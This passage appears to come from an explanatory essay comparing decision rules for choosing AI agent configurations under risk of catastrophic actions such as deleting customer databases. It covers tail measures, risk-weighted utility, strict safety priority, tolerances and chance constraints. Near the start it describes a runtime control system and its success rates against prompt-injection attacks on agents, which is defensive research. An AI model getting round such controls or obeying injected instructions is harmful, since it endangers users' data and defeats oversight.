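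*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a tail measure to control an agent while it works. Before each step, the system generates 200 possible outputs and scores the danger of each with fixed rules and another language model. It averages the scores of roughly the worst 5%, giving more weight to the more dangerous outputs, and compares the result with a risk budget for the whole job. Each risky step uses up part of the budget. If the next step would exceed what is left, the system rejects it and tries another action. After repeated failures, it ends the job with a safe reply.

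The researchers tested the system on Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents, with four models. Attacks placed in the user's request succeeded 45% of the time on average, down from 77% without a defence, and attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded 30% of the time, down from 49%. Performance on ordinary tasks did not fall (64% with the system and 62% without), but the system used 2.34 times as much computing.

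When Pan and colleagues replaced the tail measure with a plain average, the two attack rates were about 79% and 47%, close to those with no defence. This supports using a tail measure, but the comparison may overstate its benefit. An average is lower than a tail measure of the same outputs, so more steps pass unless the budget is also lowered.

The group chose the worst 5% after trying six shares between 1% and 75%. Smaller shares made the agent safer but less useful, and 5% looked like a good balance. That choice is a judgement about how much usefulness to give up for safety, the same judgement that L makes explicit. The method can also miss failures as rare as those in the example. If an action had a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, 200 sampled outputs would include the catastrophe only 18% of the time.

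### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

CVaR counts all cases inside the chosen share equally and ignores the rest. The philosopher Lara Buchak defended a more gradual rule in 2013, called risk-weighted expected utility (REU). It lists the outcomes from worst to best, starts with the utility of the worst, and adds each improvement multiplied by a function of the chance of getting it:

REU = u₁ + f(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + f(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

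Here uᵢ is the utility of outcome i and pᵢ is the probability of getting that outcome or a better one. If f(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak's main example is f(p) = p², which reduces the weight of uncertain improvements. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate it with a coin toss that wins 200 or loses 100. The average is a gain of 50, but the risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so a person with this attitude would decline the bet.

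In the running example, squaring changes little. It doubles the weight of a rare catastrophe but also changes the weight of success, so a task's score becomes approximately m² − 2Lr. B replaces A when L reaches 39 instead of 44, and C replaces B at 553 instead of 667. CVaR uses a far more extreme f, which stays at zero until p reaches 1 − α and then rises in a straight line to 1.

Buchak's theory gives up the independence axiom of expected utility. According to this axiom, if two options have the same result in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them. The economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 that many people violate it. They face two choices:

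| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Most people take the certain million in the first choice and the riskier option in the second. Yet in both choices, taking the riskier option means trading an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. The remaining 89% gives the same result whichever option a person picks, so under the independence axiom it should not matter. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money fits both preferences, but Buchak's theory can fit them. If someone values $5 million twice as much as $1 million and f(p) = p², the certain million has a value of 1 and the gamble 0.99, while in the second choice the riskier option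 has a value of 0.02 and the safer one 0.012.

Critics object that such a person cannot stick to a plan. Suppose a draw first settles whether the 89% event happens, and it does not. In both choices, the person now faces the same decision between $1 million for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. Whichever they prefer, they contradict one of their two original choices. Buchak replies that a risk attitude is a strategy for getting what one wants, and that one person may reasonably aim for a guaranteed moderate result while another aims for the possibility of a very good one. On this view, a guarantee is a feature of the whole gamble, so examining the gamble one part at a time misses it.

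Other critics accept risk aversion but want to express it differently. Some build it into the utilities, so that losing after turning down a certain million counts as a worse outcome than just having nothing. This preserves the axiom but makes the theory harder to test, because almost any choice can be justified by describing the outcomes in a suitable way. Bottomley and Williamson object that Buchak's theory violates a weaker axiom called Betweenness, which says that a person who is indifferent between two options should be equally happy to have one of them picked at random. Their theory keeps this axiom by making the extra weight depend on how bad an outcome is instead of on its rank among the possible outcomes.

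### Do many tasks make risk aversion unnecessary?

An organisation that runs 100,000 tasks a year might reply that it can ignore risk, since good and bad luck largely cancel out over many tasks. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a bet that wins $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would refuse a single toss but accept a hundred. The average gain is $125 per toss, and the chance of losing money over a hundred tosses is about 7%.

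The argument has merit, and it shows that CVaR depends on what counts as one case as well as on the share of cases included. CVaR selects C whatever L is when applied to the worst 1% of tasks, but it is much less strict when applied to the worst 1% of years. If catastrophic actions are independent, B causes about 19 of them in such years and C about 4. C then becomes preferable to B when L reaches about 400, which is fairly close to the threshold of 667 under expected value.

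But copies of one configuration do not fail independently. They share weights, instructions and tools, so an update that causes one copy to fail can cause them all to fail, and a malicious instruction on a popular web page can affect every copy that reads it. If the outcomes of any two tasks have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average outcome is at least ρ times the variance of a single outcome, however many tasks there are.

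Suppose a shared flaw causes all the catastrophic actions and appears in one year out of ten. B then has 100 catastrophic actions in that year and C has ten, with none in the other nine years. Their long-run tail rates are unchanged, so expected value ranks them as before. Over the worst 1% of years, however, C now ranks higher once L exceeds about 67. These figures are invented, and the true correlation can't be inferred from an average tail rate. Clatterbuck and colleagues point to precedents in financial markets, where fast, similar trading programs have contributed to sudden crashes.

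Repetition also doesn't help an organisation that goes bankrupt after its first catastrophe, because it never reaches the later tasks that would have made up for the loss. And it helps only those who take part in many tasks: the company's results average out over 100,000 of them, but a customer who loses their only database has no other tasks to offset the loss.

### Whose attitude to risk should count?

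The company and its customers may therefore reasonably want different configurations. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe three views, taken from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, about what attitude to risk someone should have when taking risks on another person's behalf. On the deferential view, the decision-maker should adopt that person's attitude. On the required view, an outside standard determines the right attitude. On the permissive view, any reasonable attitude is acceptable, including the decision-maker's own.

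Deferring to users would usually mean more caution than maximizing expected value would. In experiments by Holt and Laury, which the Rethink Priorities papers cite, 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse and 13% to 29% were risk-neutral, depending on the condition. But a developer often doesn't know what a particular user wants. For such cases, Buchak proposes assuming the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a driver who finds that the seat belts in a shared car are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but not to repair the belts first and arrive late.

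Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that this principle covers losses but leaves out missed gains, even though an investor whose adviser is too timid also has a complaint. Treating a loss as worse than a missed gain of the same size is already risk-averse, so the principle is partly circular as an argument for risk aversion. The reply is stronger for investments, where losses and missed gains are both sums of money, than for a deleted database, whose owner may never recover it.

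If an agent acts recklessly, its developer may face lawsuits, lose customers' trust and share the moral blame. Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, conclude that developers should usually offer a limited menu of agents with fixed risk profiles and publish each one's record, as pension providers do with funds. They reproduce a table of fund records in which a cautious portfolio has an average return of 8.1% a year and a maximum loss of 14%, while an aggressive one has an average return of 10% and a maximum loss of 44.4%. An organisation could similarly list the mean score and tail rate for A, B and C.

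If nobody chooses an attitude to risk, the model's default applies. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports stable attitudes in simulated tasks such as steering a drone and sorting patients by urgency. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered nine models choices between a guaranteed number of tokens and a 50/50 gamble worth ten tokens on average. Five were more or less cautious depending on who would receive the tokens. Kimi K3 treated the gamble as worth 9.6 guaranteed tokens when it chose for itself but only 7.8 when it chose for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol made no such distinction and came close to maximising the expected number of tokens throughout.

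The models also became more risk-averse as the stakes rose. In a similar test with dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when a gamble was worth $10 on average, but gave up about 8% of the expected value for certainty when it was worth $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% at the lower stakes and about 24% at the higher. A trial with small sums may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will handle large ones. These were hypothetical gambles with even odds, so they are an even weaker guide to how an agent treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster.

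A menu of agents suits cases when the person choosing also bears the loss. A programmer who knows A's tail rate can reasonably accept the risk for a private project. A company that picks A to manage its customers' records accepts the risk on behalf of customers who may never have heard of the agent and gain little from its extra speed. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's condition that exposing people to a risk is acceptable only within a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. By that standard, the company should consider its customers' losses when choosing the share of worst cases, or the curve, even if it could afford A's hundred catastrophic actions a year.

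## Should safety come strictly first?

A company that manages other people's records may decide that no number of extra finished tasks justifies exposing those people to more risk. The lexicographic rule follows this principle by choosing the configuration with the lowest tail rate and using the mean score only to break exact ties. Dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

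In the running example, the rule ranks the configurations C, D, B, A. Putting performance first reverses the order. No two of the four have the same tail rate or mean score, so the second criterion has no effect in either case.

### The continuity axiom

Strict priority conflicts with one of the assumptions behind expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses as if maximising the average of a single number. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, start from these axioms:

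- Completeness: the person can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers p to q and q to r also prefers p to r.
- Independence, the axiom that Buchak's theory gives up: whatever two options have in common does not affect the choice between them.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Consider a gamble that ends in either a successful task or a catastrophic action. Continuity requires some probability of catastrophe at which this gamble is exactly as good as a certain ordinary failure. If L is 500, that probability is 1 in 501. For someone who puts safety strictly first, no such probability exists, because the gamble is worse than the failure if there is any chance of catastrophe, however small, and better if there is none.

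Shakerinava and colleagues make this jump an axiom, "Safety First", which says that an option with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every option without one. They keep the other axioms but require continuity only among safe outcomes. They then prove that a person who follows these axioms must rank options by the probability of avoiding the unsafe outcome, and use the expected utility of the safe outcomes only to break ties. Their proof extends Hausner's 1954 theorem that, without continuity, a person's utility is a list of numbers compared in order.

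Strict priority is therefore a consistent preference, but few organisations have it. An organisation that did would never run A, B, C or D, because leaving the tasks undone carries no risk that an agent will delete a database. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off against each other, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

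### When a large enough L gives the same choice

The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that a lexicographic order over continuous quantities has no numerical utility function. So if safety comes strictly first, no formula can assign a number to every combination of tail rate and mean score so that better combinations always get higher numbers.

Suppose such a formula existed. At each tail rate, it would give a mean score of 100% a higher number than a mean score of 0%, which leaves an interval between the two numbers. The intervals for different tail rates could not overlap, because every configuration with the lower tail rate must beat every configuration with the higher one. Each interval would therefore contain at least one fraction, such as 3/7, that lies in no other interval. But there are more possible tail rates than fractions, so the formula cannot exist.

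A fixed, finite list avoids this problem. In the running example, any L above 667 selects C, and any L above 1,000 reproduces the whole safety-first order. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *SPA*, a method for training language models to put harmlessness or honesty before helpfulness, prove a general version. If an answer's total score is λ times its safety score plus its helpfulness score, safety always comes first as long as:

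λ > 2M / d

Here M is the largest absolute value the helpfulness score can take, and d is the smallest difference between two unequal safety scores. Helpfulness can change the total by at most 2M, while any difference in safety changes it by at least λd. The method scores answers in whole numbers from 1 to 10, so M is 10, d is 1, and any λ above 20 puts safety first. In the running example, M is 1 and d is 4 in 100,000, the gap between C and D, so any L above 50,000 puts safety first, whatever the mean scores.

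That guarantee can fail when a new option appears. Suppose configuration F has a mean score of 70% and a tail rate of 0.9 in 100,000. The lexicographic rule ranks F above C, but with an L of 60,000, a year of C is worth 20,000 successful tasks and a year of F only 16,000. F completes 10,000 fewer tasks successfully each year than C and has one fewer catastrophic action per decade, so it is worth more only if L exceeds 100,000. Another option could have a tail rate even closer to F's and need an even higher L. Since two tail rates can be arbitrarily close, no finite L works for every future list.

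The same limitation affects the design of safe agents. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores: deference to people, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects, and success at its task. The weights are far enough apart for safety to prevail over the task, but only if the task score has an upper bound B and any irreversible effect carries a minimum penalty c. The weight on avoiding such effects must then be more than 2B/c times the weight on the task. If c could shrink towards zero, the necessary weight would grow without limit.

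### Lexicographic reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, usually with a single reward. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) generalised a method from 1998 to extend this training to several rewards in strict order of priority.

In one family of their algorithms, the agent keeps a separate estimate of each action's future reward for each objective. To choose an action, it first discards any whose safety estimate is more than a small tolerance τ below the best. From the rest, it picks the one with the highest performance estimate.

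The other family of methods adjusts the agent's behaviour directly. It optimises the first reward and then, more slowly, the second, with a penalty for any loss on the first. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, object that this still trades one objective off against the other. Their method pursues lower-priority goals only through actions that are close to optimal for the higher-priority ones.

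Skalse and colleagues proved that the first family eventually learns the correct behaviour if the tolerance τ is smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions. In general, that difference can't be known in advance. With a larger τ, the eventual loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards for each step of delay. If γ is 0.99, the loss can reach 100 times τ, because the agent may give up a little safety with every command in a long task.

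The group tested its algorithms on three simulated tasks, alongside three rival methods that work with limits on cost or risk:

- **Balancing a pole on a cart without leaving a safe area.** The lexicographic algorithms all learned fairly safe behaviour. One of them earned about as much reward as standard algorithms that ignored safety.
- **Crossing a grid with unsafe squares.** The same algorithm was the safest of all but earned no reward. Two other lexicographic algorithms earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the rivals.
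- **Driving through a busy intersection.** Every algorithm collided about as often as an agent that acted at random, but they still got better at reaching the destination.

The intersection result is more of a warning for safety-critical work, although Skalse and colleagues describe it as a graceful failure because the agents at least learned the second objective. Strict priority selects the safest behaviour the agent can find and then improves performance, even if that behaviour is still dangerous.

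These algorithms also do not guarantee safety during training, when the agent is trying out actions to learn their effects. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) discusses methods that can put safety first during this period by blocking, replacing or adjusting an unsafe action just before the agent carries it out.

### Why performance almost never counts

*Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2009) illustrates the main objection to strict priority with a house buyer who cares most about price. A strict rule requires the buyer to choose the cheaper house whenever prices differ, but hardly anyone would give up a much better neighbourhood to save a few dollars.

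Two configurations will seldom have the same measured rate of catastrophic failure, even if their true rates are equal. Suppose both have a true rate of 1 in 100,000, and an organisation tests each on a million tasks. It should expect about ten catastrophic actions from each, but the two counts will be equal only about 9% of the time. In the other 91% of cases, a strict safety-first rule would choose between them by chance, even if one completes twice as many tasks as the other.

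In small tests, a rule meant to put safety above everything can make the opposite error and choose the most dangerous configuration. In a test of 1,000 tasks, A has a 37% chance of taking no catastrophic action. When that happens, no other configuration can have a lower count, so A is chosen, either outright or because its mean score breaks the tie.

Putting safety strictly first can mean giving up a lot of helpfulness for a tiny gain in harmlessness. In Huang and colleagues' results on one set of prompts, Llama-3.1-8B scored 9.90 out of 10 for harmlessness and 7.14 for helpfulness with their full method. A variant with a different training algorithm scored 9.96 and 5.80. A strict rule would choose the variant, losing 1.34 points of helpfulness to gain 0.06 points of harmlessness. Another language model assigned these scores, so the 0.06-point gap may be noise.

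If safety comes strictly first, an agent that does nothing ranks above every useful one, because its tail rate is zero. The safest algorithm in the grid experiment came close to this, since it never earned a reward. An organisation could exclude idle agents by requiring a minimum mean score, but safety would then no longer come strictly first.

Strict priority makes more sense when several useful options have exactly zero risk. For example, agents without permission to delete anything all tie at zero deleted databases, so strict priority selects the best performer among them. Shakerinava and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent looks for a short path to a target. If some paths avoid the unsafe area completely, strict priority selects the shortest of those, while a penalty for risk may favour a shortcut through the unsafe area. These ties disappear when the work requires permissions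 that the agent could misuse.

### Adding a tolerance

The usual repair is to treat two rates as equal if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, gives an example with three possible actions:

| Expected violations | Expected reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Wins under strict priority |
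| 0.2 | 15 | Wins with a tolerance of 0.3 |
| 1 | 20 | Loses under both rules |

Alcaraz also trained a simulated taxi with a tolerance of one violation. It took a shortcut across the pavement and earned more reward than a taxi that followed the strict rule. A tolerance also stops the agent from rejecting a good action because of a tiny error in its estimates, such as 0.998 instead of 0.999.

The next table applies the repair to the running example, measuring the tolerance from C's tail rate, the lowest on the list:

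| Tolerance, per 100,000 tasks | Configurations within it | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 4 | C | C |
| 4 to just under 9 | C, D | D |
| 9 to just under 99 | B, C, D | B |
| 99 or more | A, B, C, D | A |

A tolerance of 1 in 10,000, or 10 per 100,000, therefore selects B. Every configuration is selected at some tolerance, even D, which no value of L selects. The organisation no longer has to state L, but its choice now depends on the tolerance as much as it did on L.

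A team might base the tolerance on the precision of its tests and ignore any difference too small to detect. This is a reasonable way to handle weak evidence, but it doesn't account for harm. A test may not detect a difference of nine catastrophic actions per 100,000 tasks, but at 100,000 tasks a year, that difference could still mean nine more deleted databases annually.

Alcaraz also suggests setting the tolerance as a percentage of the range between the best and worst options. This lets bad options influence the result, as they do when a scorecard rescales its criteria. With all four configurations, 10% of the range is 9.9 per 100,000, and B wins. Removing A, the most dangerous configuration, reduces that tolerance to 0.9 per 100,000, and C wins.

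### How pairwise comparisons can run in a circle

A tolerance causes a different problem when an organisation compares configurations two at a time. Suppose that it has three candidates and ignores differences in tail rate of up to 1.5 in 100,000:

| Configuration | Tail rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 in 100,000 | 80% |
| Y | 2 in 100,000 | 81% |
| Z | 3 in 100,000 | 82% |

Y beats X because their tail rates count as equal and Y has the higher mean score. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z because X's tail rate is lower by 2 in 100,000, which is more than the tolerance. Each candidate loses to one of the others, so none is the best.

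Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, illustrated this pattern with an employer who cares most about applicants' intelligence. Because test scores are imprecise, the employer chooses the more experienced applicant when two IQ scores differ by three points or less. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder and noted that it is particularly appealing when the main criterion is noisy, as measured rates of rare catastrophic failure are.

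Tversky also tested whether people choose this way. Students picked between pairs of gambles in which a higher chance of winning came with a smaller prize. Of eight students selected because their earlier choices hinted at the pattern, six made circular choices. They tended to take the larger prize when the chances of winning were close and the better chance when the gap was wide. Afterwards, the students said they were almost certain that their preferences had been consistent.

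In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered these data and argued that there is still no unambiguous evidence of such circles in human choice. Their objection is about how people choose, so it is not a defense of the rule, which produces a circle for X, Y and Z whoever applies it.

An organisation that upgrades its agent step by step may never notice that its preferences are circular. It starts with X, accepts Y because the increase in the tail rate is within the tolerance, and later accepts Z on the same grounds, even though it would have rejected Z in a direct comparison with X. If each upgrade adds 1 in 100,000 to the tail rate, ten upgrades raise it from 1 in 100,000 to 11 in 100,000, although every upgrade passed the check.

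Checking for statistically significant differences has the same weakness. Two successive increases in risk can each be too small to detect, even when their sum is not. Comparing each new version with the safest earlier version, as well as with the current one, would reveal the combined increase.

### Comparing with the safest option only

Manzini and Mariotti avoid the circle by considering all the options together. Their procedure discards every option that is worse than the best by more than the tolerance, then moves to the next criterion. Among X, Y and Z, the lowest tail rate is 1 in 100,000, so the limit is 2.5 in 100,000. Z exceeds that limit and is discarded, and Y is chosen over X because its mean score is higher.

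The drawback is that the choice between two options can depend on a third. Without X, the limit rises to 3.5 in 100,000 and Z beats Y. Adding X changes the choice from Z to Y, even though X itself is not chosen. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding or removing an option nobody chooses should make no difference.

As with rank reversal, the change is easier to defend when the new option carries information, as X does. But a useless option can have the same effect. Suppose the organisation chooses among A, B, C and D with a tolerance of 9.5 per 100,000, which selects B. Someone then adds an agent that does nothing. This adds no information, because everyone already knew that an idle agent deletes nothing. But the lowest tail rate falls to zero, so the limit falls from 10.5 to 9.5 per 100,000 and B is excluded. The rule now selects D, whose mean score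 is five percentage points lower than B's.

To prevent this, the organisation can set a reference rate before it sees the candidates and measure the tolerance from that rate. This removes both the circle and the influence of unchosen options, and it makes the rule a fixed limit on the tail rate.

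## How does a limit on risk work?

The threshold rule picks the best mean score among the configurations that stay within a fixed limit. With m for the mean score, r for the tail rate and α for the limit, the rule is:

choose the highest m for which r ≤ α

If two permitted configurations tie on mean score, the one with the lower tail rate wins. In the running example, the limit decides everything:

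| Limit | Permitted | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | A, B, C, D | A |
| 1 in 10,000 | B, C, D | B |
| 5 in 100,000 | C, D | D |
| 1 in 100,000 | C | C |
| Anything lower | None | None |

A limit on risk can reject every candidate, whereas a weighted score or a strict priority for safety always selects one, even if all of them are dangerous. If the limit rejects them all, the organisation has to get the work done some other way. An agent that does nothing passes any limit, but it never wins if a useful agent also passes.

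### From safety-first investing to chance constraints

Economists first studied such rules for investors who feared ruin. In 1952 A. D. Roy proposed choosing the investments with the smallest chance of ending below a disaster level. Telser (1955), in *Safety First and Hedging*, fixed the largest acceptable chance of disaster instead and maximised the average result. Watts, Atwood and colleagues (1989), in *Safety First Programming*, set both rules beside a third, by Kataoka. If z is the investor's income, g the disaster level and E(z) the average income, the three are:

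| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Roy | minimise P(z < g) |
| Telser | maximise E(z), subject to P(z < g) ≤ α |
| Kataoka | maximise g, subject to P(z < g) ≤ α |

Kataoka's rule amounts to choosing the option with the best value at risk. Telser's rule is the same as the threshold rule if we define "disaster" as a catastrophic action in a single task and use the mean score instead of income.

With the same definition of disaster, Roy's rule picks C, as strict priority for safety does. The result can change if disaster instead means a year whose overall result is too low. Suppose L is 100 and the organisation needs work worth at least 80,000 successful tasks a year. C's average result is slightly below that target, so C would miss it in about 73% of years. B would practically never miss it, so Roy's rule picks B.

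Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, turned limits of this kind into a general planning method. As Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, it grew out of work for Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had to schedule heating oil without knowing how cold the winter would be. Their first model treated the weather as an opponent trying to do the company harm, which was too pessimistic. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some winters would have exhausted any stock it could hold, and it had already run short several times. The planners therefore rewrote the policy as a condition that had to hold almost always:

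maximise E[f(x, b)], subject to P(g(x, b) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − α

Here x is the plan, b is chance events such as the weather, f is the result, and g is a function that is at least zero when the condition holds (for example, the supply of oil minus the demand). The second half of the formula is called a chance constraint. For an agent, x is the configuration and the condition is that a task ends without a catastrophic action.

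### The price that a limit implies

An organisation that sets a limit does not have to state L, but its choice of configuration often implies a range for L. As before, choosing B is consistent with any L between 44 and 667, while choosing D is not consistent with any value of L.

The limit's shadow price helps to explain the difference. A shadow price is the amount by which the best achievable result improves when a limit is relaxed by one unit. Here it is the number of successful tasks gained for each extra catastrophic action allowed:

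| Limit relaxed, per 100,000 tasks | New choice | Extra successful tasks | Extra catastrophic actions | Gain per catastrophic action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 5 | C to D | 1,000 | 4 | 250 |
| From 5 to 10 | D to B | 5,000 | 5 | 1,000 |
| From 10 to 100 | B to A | 4,000 | 90 | 44 |

No fixed penalty per catastrophic action would make D the best choice, because moving from D to the next riskier candidate gains more performance per added catastrophic action than moving to D from the next safer one. These gains are averages over each step. Relaxing the limit from 6 to 9 gains nothing, because no candidate has a tail rate in that range.

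*Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* (Arzac, 1974) gives an example of the same pattern with mixtures of two invented assets. As the permitted chance of ruin rises, Telser's rule selects three portfolios, with a 35%, 55% and 75% chance of ruin and an expected wealth of 0.89, 0.97 and 1.12. The first step up gains 0.08 and the second gains 0.15, for the same increase in the chance of ruin, so no fixed penalty for ruin selects the middle portfolio. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (Everett, 1963) showed that any choice selected by a fixed penalty is also a correct answer under some limit, but that there may be no penalty that selects the correct answer under a given limit.

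A fixed limit also breaks the continuity and independence axioms, as Arzac points out. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000. A exceeds it, so the organisation prefers C. The organisation then decides to give the agent only one task in twenty, chosen at random, and leave the others undone. Measured over all tasks, A's rate falls to 5 in 100,000. Both agents are now within the limit, so the organisation prefers A for its higher mean score. The undone tasks are the same with either agent, so under the independence axiom they should not affect the choice.

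Arzac concludes that an investor who accepts expected utility theory should not fix α beforehand. The investor should find the best option at every limit, discard any that would not be best under some fixed trade-off between return and risk, and then choose from the rest. This avoids giving up too much return for a small gain in safety, but it lets managers steer the choice after seeing the results, as they can with L.

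### When harm really does jump

D can be a sensible choice if exceeding a certain number of catastrophic actions causes a large extra loss. Suppose L is 100 and a major customer will also cancel a contract worth 100,000 successful tasks if there are more than twelve catastrophic actions in a year. If the actions are independent, A is almost certain to exceed twelve, while the chance is 21% for B, 0.2% for D and practically zero for C. On average, a year of D is then worth about 80,300 successful tasks, compared with 79,900 for C and 64,200 for B.

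This choice is consistent with expected utility theory, because the consequences themselves change abruptly. The early safety-first rules were designed for similar cases. In Arzac's version, disaster begins at a "survival" level of wealth, below which an investor has to drastically change how they live or do business, as in bankruptcy. An organisation could be in the same position if its insurance policy pays out only up to a certain number of claims, or if a regulator withdraws its licence after repeated accidents.

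### The sharp edge

Without such a jump, the threshold rule treats nearly identical configurations in opposite ways. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and a new configuration has a mean score of 95% and a tail rate of 10.1 in 100,000. The rule excludes this configuration, which would complete 9,000 more tasks a year than B and cause one more catastrophic action per decade.

Once a configuration is below the limit, making it safer does not improve its ranking. A configuration with a mean score of 85.9% and no catastrophic actions would rank below B, even though choosing it would prevent ten catastrophic actions a year and give up only 100 successful tasks. A developer whose customers use this rule therefore has a reason to let risk rise to the limit, for instance by removing a confirmation step that slows the agent down.

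A limit on the tail rate also ignores how severe each catastrophic action is. Two configurations with the same rate pass or fail together, even if one destroys a single database at a time and the other destroys fifty. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compares chance constraints with models that include the cost of correcting a failed plan. It concludes that planners lose much of the practical usefulness when they switch to chance constraints, which it calls "seriously deficient" for modelling decisions.

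Philosophers have questioned the sharp edge that a limit on moral risk creates. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney asks how a 27% chance of breaking a promise could be entirely acceptable and a 28% chance strictly forbidden. Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from a weak principle of rational choice. In one example, someone has a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint a house that afternoon. Tarsney assumes that keeping a promise is better than any ordinary benefit and breaking one is worse than any ordinary loss. Once the chance that there was a promise reaches 50%, helping the friend is at least as likely as going to the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels, so there is no good reason to go to the game.

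A threshold of 50% is far too lax for grave harms, as Tarsney acknowledges with the example of a judge who has a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person. The threshold can fall close to zero when the decision-maker is also very unsure about the value of everything else at stake, but its level then depends on how unsure they are. An organisation that wants a figure like 1 in 10,000 still has to justify it in another way.

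### How small risks add up

A limit of 1 in 10,000 per task allows an expected ten catastrophic actions in 100,000 tasks. If tasks are independent, the chance of at least one in n tasks is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 1 in 10,000 tasks ends in catastrophic failure, the organisation has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through the year without one. To keep the yearly chance of a catastrophic failure below 1%, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 10 million, which is a hundred times lower than C's and very hard to confirm by testing. It could also meet that limit by keeping C and running only about 1,000 tasks a year.

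The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith used this arithmetic against moral theories that forbid certain acts absolutely. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), they asked what such a theory requires when nobody is sure whether an act is of the forbidden kind. A natural answer is to permit the act if the probability that it is forbidden is below a threshold. In their counterexample, two skiers are each about to trigger an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier. The theory allows killing a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person who is unaware of the danger.

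Suppose the threshold is a 5% chance of shooting an innocent person, and two skiers each have an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Each shot, considered separately, is permitted, but shooting both skiers is forbidden because the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.8%.

*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) applies the argument to criminal courts. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, they would almost certainly punish someone innocent over millions of trials. An organisation that deploys an agent is in a similar position, since it applies one policy to a very large number of cases.

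Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* that the threshold view avoids the paradox if the prohibition exists to protect individuals, so that each person's objection is considered separately. Each skier faces a 4% risk of being wrongly killed, and nobody faces the combined 7.8%. Similarly, if 1,000 customers each have 100 tasks a year, B exposes each customer to about a 1% annual risk of a catastrophic action, even though ten such actions are expected across all customers.

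Huemer objects that this permits terrible acts as long as chance selects the victims. Suppose no individual may face more than a 10% risk. To end a war, a soldier can either shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. The limit forbids the shooting but permits destroying the city, because each civilian in the ten cities faces only a 10% risk. Likewise, an agent that was certain to delete the database of one randomly chosen customer every day would pass a strict limit per customer if there were a million customers. Such a limit protects individuals from bearing too much of the risk, but the organisation also needs a limit on the total risk.

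Tarsney replies by judging each choice separately and denying that the combination has a risk of its own that needs judging. On this view, someone may shoot both skiers with one bullet only if they could also shoot each one separately, although the result is the same. Tarsney accepts this awkward consequence as a drawback of the view. The reply is little help to an organisation choosing a configuration, because that choice is a single decision covering all 100,000 tasks.

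Another possibility is to count the risks a person has already taken. Huemer finds this absurd for juries, because the proof needed to convict would depend on which earlier trials the jurors had sat on. The idea is much less strange for a company, which can estimate its number of tasks in advance and divide a yearly risk allowance among them. The system by Pan and colleagues already does something similar on a small scale by giving an agent a risk budget for each job.

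### Task, configuration, company or year?

A limit per task is the easiest to apply, but whether an agent meets it can depend on how the organisation counts tasks. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying each database it moves. If the organisation counts moving ten databases as one task, the risk per task is about 1 in 1,000. If it counts ten tasks, the risk per task is 1 in 10,000, so the same work could fail the limit under the first count and pass under the second. A per-task limit also allows total harm to grow with the amount of work.

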